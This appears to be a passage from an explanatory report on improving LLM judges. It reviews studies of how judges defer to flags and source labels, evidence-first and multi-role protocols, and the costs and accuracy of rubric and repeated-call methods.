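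Asking a judge to reconsider can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. In an earlier trial on 30 pairs, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to revisit its verdicts in light of the analyser's warnings. It changed seven verdicts, and in five of these it wrongly reported a flaw in a function that developers had already fixed. That prompt didn't tell the judge to keep its verdict unless it had confirmed a warning, so the later prompt, which does, may prevent some of these errors.

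If developers store both verdicts for each transcript, they can see how often the flag changed the verdict and reread only those cases. A second pass without new evidence is less promising, since self-critique in Yin and colleagues' study left most of Claude's errors about fake citations uncorrected.

### Writing down the evidence first

A judge can also collect its evidence before it is allowed to choose. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three ways of judging pairs of summaries:

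- In the direct protocol, the judge chose a summary and briefly explained why.
- In the criteria protocol, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.
- In the evidence-first protocol, it wrote notes on each criterion with quotations and no verdict. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without adding evidence, and the scores decided the verdict.

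The summaries usually came from the same language model and had nearly the same content. The prompt labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as produced by a traditional method. These labels only name a source, so they resemble a flag less than an earlier verdict would. In other conditions, the researchers removed the labels, swapped them, or replaced them with placebo labels that looked credible but contained no useful information.

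Tapwal and colleagues measured how much of the change in verdicts went towards the summary that the label favoured:

> share towards the label = L / (L + O + T)

L is the increase in verdicts for the favoured summary, compared with judging without labels. O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

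With the criteria protocol, Gemma 2 9B chose the favoured summary in 97 of 1,000 pairs without labels and in 680 with true labels. Its choices of the other summary rose from 63 to 105, and its ties fell. L is therefore 0.583, O is 0.042 and the share is 0.93. With the evidence-first protocol, the same judge's choices of the favoured summary rose from 34 to 39 and its choices of the other summary from 29 to 36, which gives a share of 0.42. That share describes only 12 extra choices in 1,000 pairs, so it means little without the size of the movement.

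The table gives averages for five small open models, calculated from the published counts.

| Protocol | Verdict | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | First summary better | 51% | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| | Tie | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Criteria | First summary better | 14% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| | Tie | 76% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Evidence first | First summary better | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
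| | Tie | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The criteria did not stop the labels from swaying the judges. Without labels, the judges called most pairs a tie, but with labels they found reasons to prefer one summary. The placebo average also combines shifts in opposite directions, because Qwen2.5 7B moved strongly towards the second summary while the other four judges moved towards the first.

The results for swapped labels are hard to interpret. By the study's definition, swapping should have favoured the second summary, but the direct and criteria judges still mostly chose the first. Tapwal and colleagues describe this in one place as following the misleading label and in another as moving against it. Whichever description is right, the evidence-first verdicts hardly changed.

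That stability may be weak evidence, because most of the pairs were probably ties. Two people compared 100 of them, and one called 94 ties and the other 92, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have done very well. The test shows that the evidence-first judges didn't invent a preference, but not that they could recognise a better summary when a label pointed to the worse one. A flag judge that defaulted to the neutral answer in the same way might answer CANNOT CONFIRM to every flag.

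In another test by Tapwal and colleagues, judges gave a verdict with swapped labels and then learned the true ones. They changed 75% to 85% of their verdicts in the direct and criteria protocols, compared with 5% to 22% in the evidence-first protocol. Committing to a verdict first may therefore offer little protection unless the judge has also written down the evidence for it. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

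### A case for the flag and a case against it

Some practitioners split the argument across separate model calls. [INSERT CHAOS]'s *The Prover, The Skeptic, and The Judge*, a blog post about automated security testing, describes a system with three roles. The prover, a cheap model, reports a vulnerability with its evidence. The skeptic, a stronger model, tries to show that the report is false. The judge weighs both cases and marks the finding as confirmed, refuted, inconclusive or needing a manual test.

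The skeptic starts with a clean context and sees the claim and evidence but not the prover's private reasoning. Its prompt lists specific tests. For example, if the prover claims to have reached protected data, the skeptic loads the same page while logged out to check whether the data was already public. The author considers these tests essential and writes that telling the skeptic only to "be skeptical" "buys you nothing".

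The post says the process uses "lots" of tokens, since the stronger models do the later work and a finding may go around the loop more than once. It reports no measurements, so it can't show that three roles work better than one well-prompted judge. A lighter version runs all three roles in one session, which saves money but lets the skeptic see the prover's reasoning.

For the 200 transcripts, one model call would argue that the user wanted help causing harm, and another would argue that the question was innocent. A model told to argue for innocence can nearly always produce an argument, so the deciding call would have to weigh the quality of the two arguments, not just note that an objection exists. Opposing calls may add less here than in security work, where a skeptic can run a new test, because both calls have only the same transcript to read.

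### Rubrics, reasoning and repeated calls

More general ways to improve a judge might also help. *Judging the Judges* compared nine, including a plain prompt. Five models from 2024 and 2025 chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. One test set, MT-Bench, used ordinary answers that people had compared. The other, LLMBar, used pairs in which the worse answer was superficially appealing.

The table gives the average change in agreement with the correct or human answer for four methods, with the range across models in brackets. The changes are calculated from the published scores.

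| Method | Calls | MT-Bench (points) | LLMBar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric with five criteria | 1 | +1.0 (−1.0 to +2.2) | −1.4 (−8.0 to +2.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | +2.2 (+0.2 to +7.2) | +4.6 (0 to +13.0) |
| Same prompt twice, answers in reverse order | 2 | +2.1 (+0.7 to +4.7) | −6.1 (−11.1 to −1.5) |
| Rubric and reasoning, run twice in reverse order | 2 | +4.7 (−0.5 to +11.5) | −4.6 (−13.0 to +4.0) |

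Extra calls helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, largely because the software recorded a tie whenever the two calls disagreed. People had labeled 24% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties, but every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie there was a mistake. A company that runs its flag judge twice and records disagreements as CANNOT CONFIRM would have the same problem unless staff review those cases.

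Making more calls to a smaller model can still cost less than using a larger one. With the combined method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method agreed 69.5% of the time at about $0.015, and the difference in agreement is too small to show which model is better.

The judge saw no earlier verdict in any of these tests, so a better score here doesn't mean it deferred less. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest single-call method on both sets, but it did not reduce the effect of earlier scores when Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it.

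### The case for keeping the instruction

An instruction needs only one call per flag, and the judge can still use whatever useful information the flag contains. In the RFC test, calling the record unverified worked about as well as hiding it for three of the four judges. On Kapetanovic and colleagues' 441 messages, GPT-4.1 gave 213 correct verdicts when it saw a wrong label with a warning, and 215 when it saw a neutral prompt and no label. Every label was wrong, which should have favoured hiding them. If the labels had often been right, the warned judge might have given more correct verdicts than the judge that saw no label.

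Other research is mixed. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, Sumita and colleagues found that making models aware of cognitive biases reduced those biases, but Lou and Sun found that instructions to ignore an anchor didn't fully remove its effect. Liu and Gao cite a study of code quality in which models accepted false premises unless the prompt asked them to reason from the evidence first.

The contrast in Liu and Gao's results is also less sharp than it first appears. Recasting the clearances gained a net five functions out of 66 on new code, and the separate check gained a net 17 out of 141. The second result is statistically firmer, partly because the test was larger, but Liu and Gao never compared the two on the same new functions. The separate check produced no clear gain for qwen-plus.

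The more elaborate procedures also depend on wording. The checking call must compare each claim with the code and quote the deciding line, and the skeptic must work through a list of tests. These instructions give the model a specific task whose result someone can inspect. A developer with a budget for only one call can do part of this by requiring the judge to quote the passage that supports or contradicts the flag before it answers. When Liu and Gao asked for such quotations, detection rose by 11 points, but the gain was not significant after correction and they didn't repeat the test on new code.
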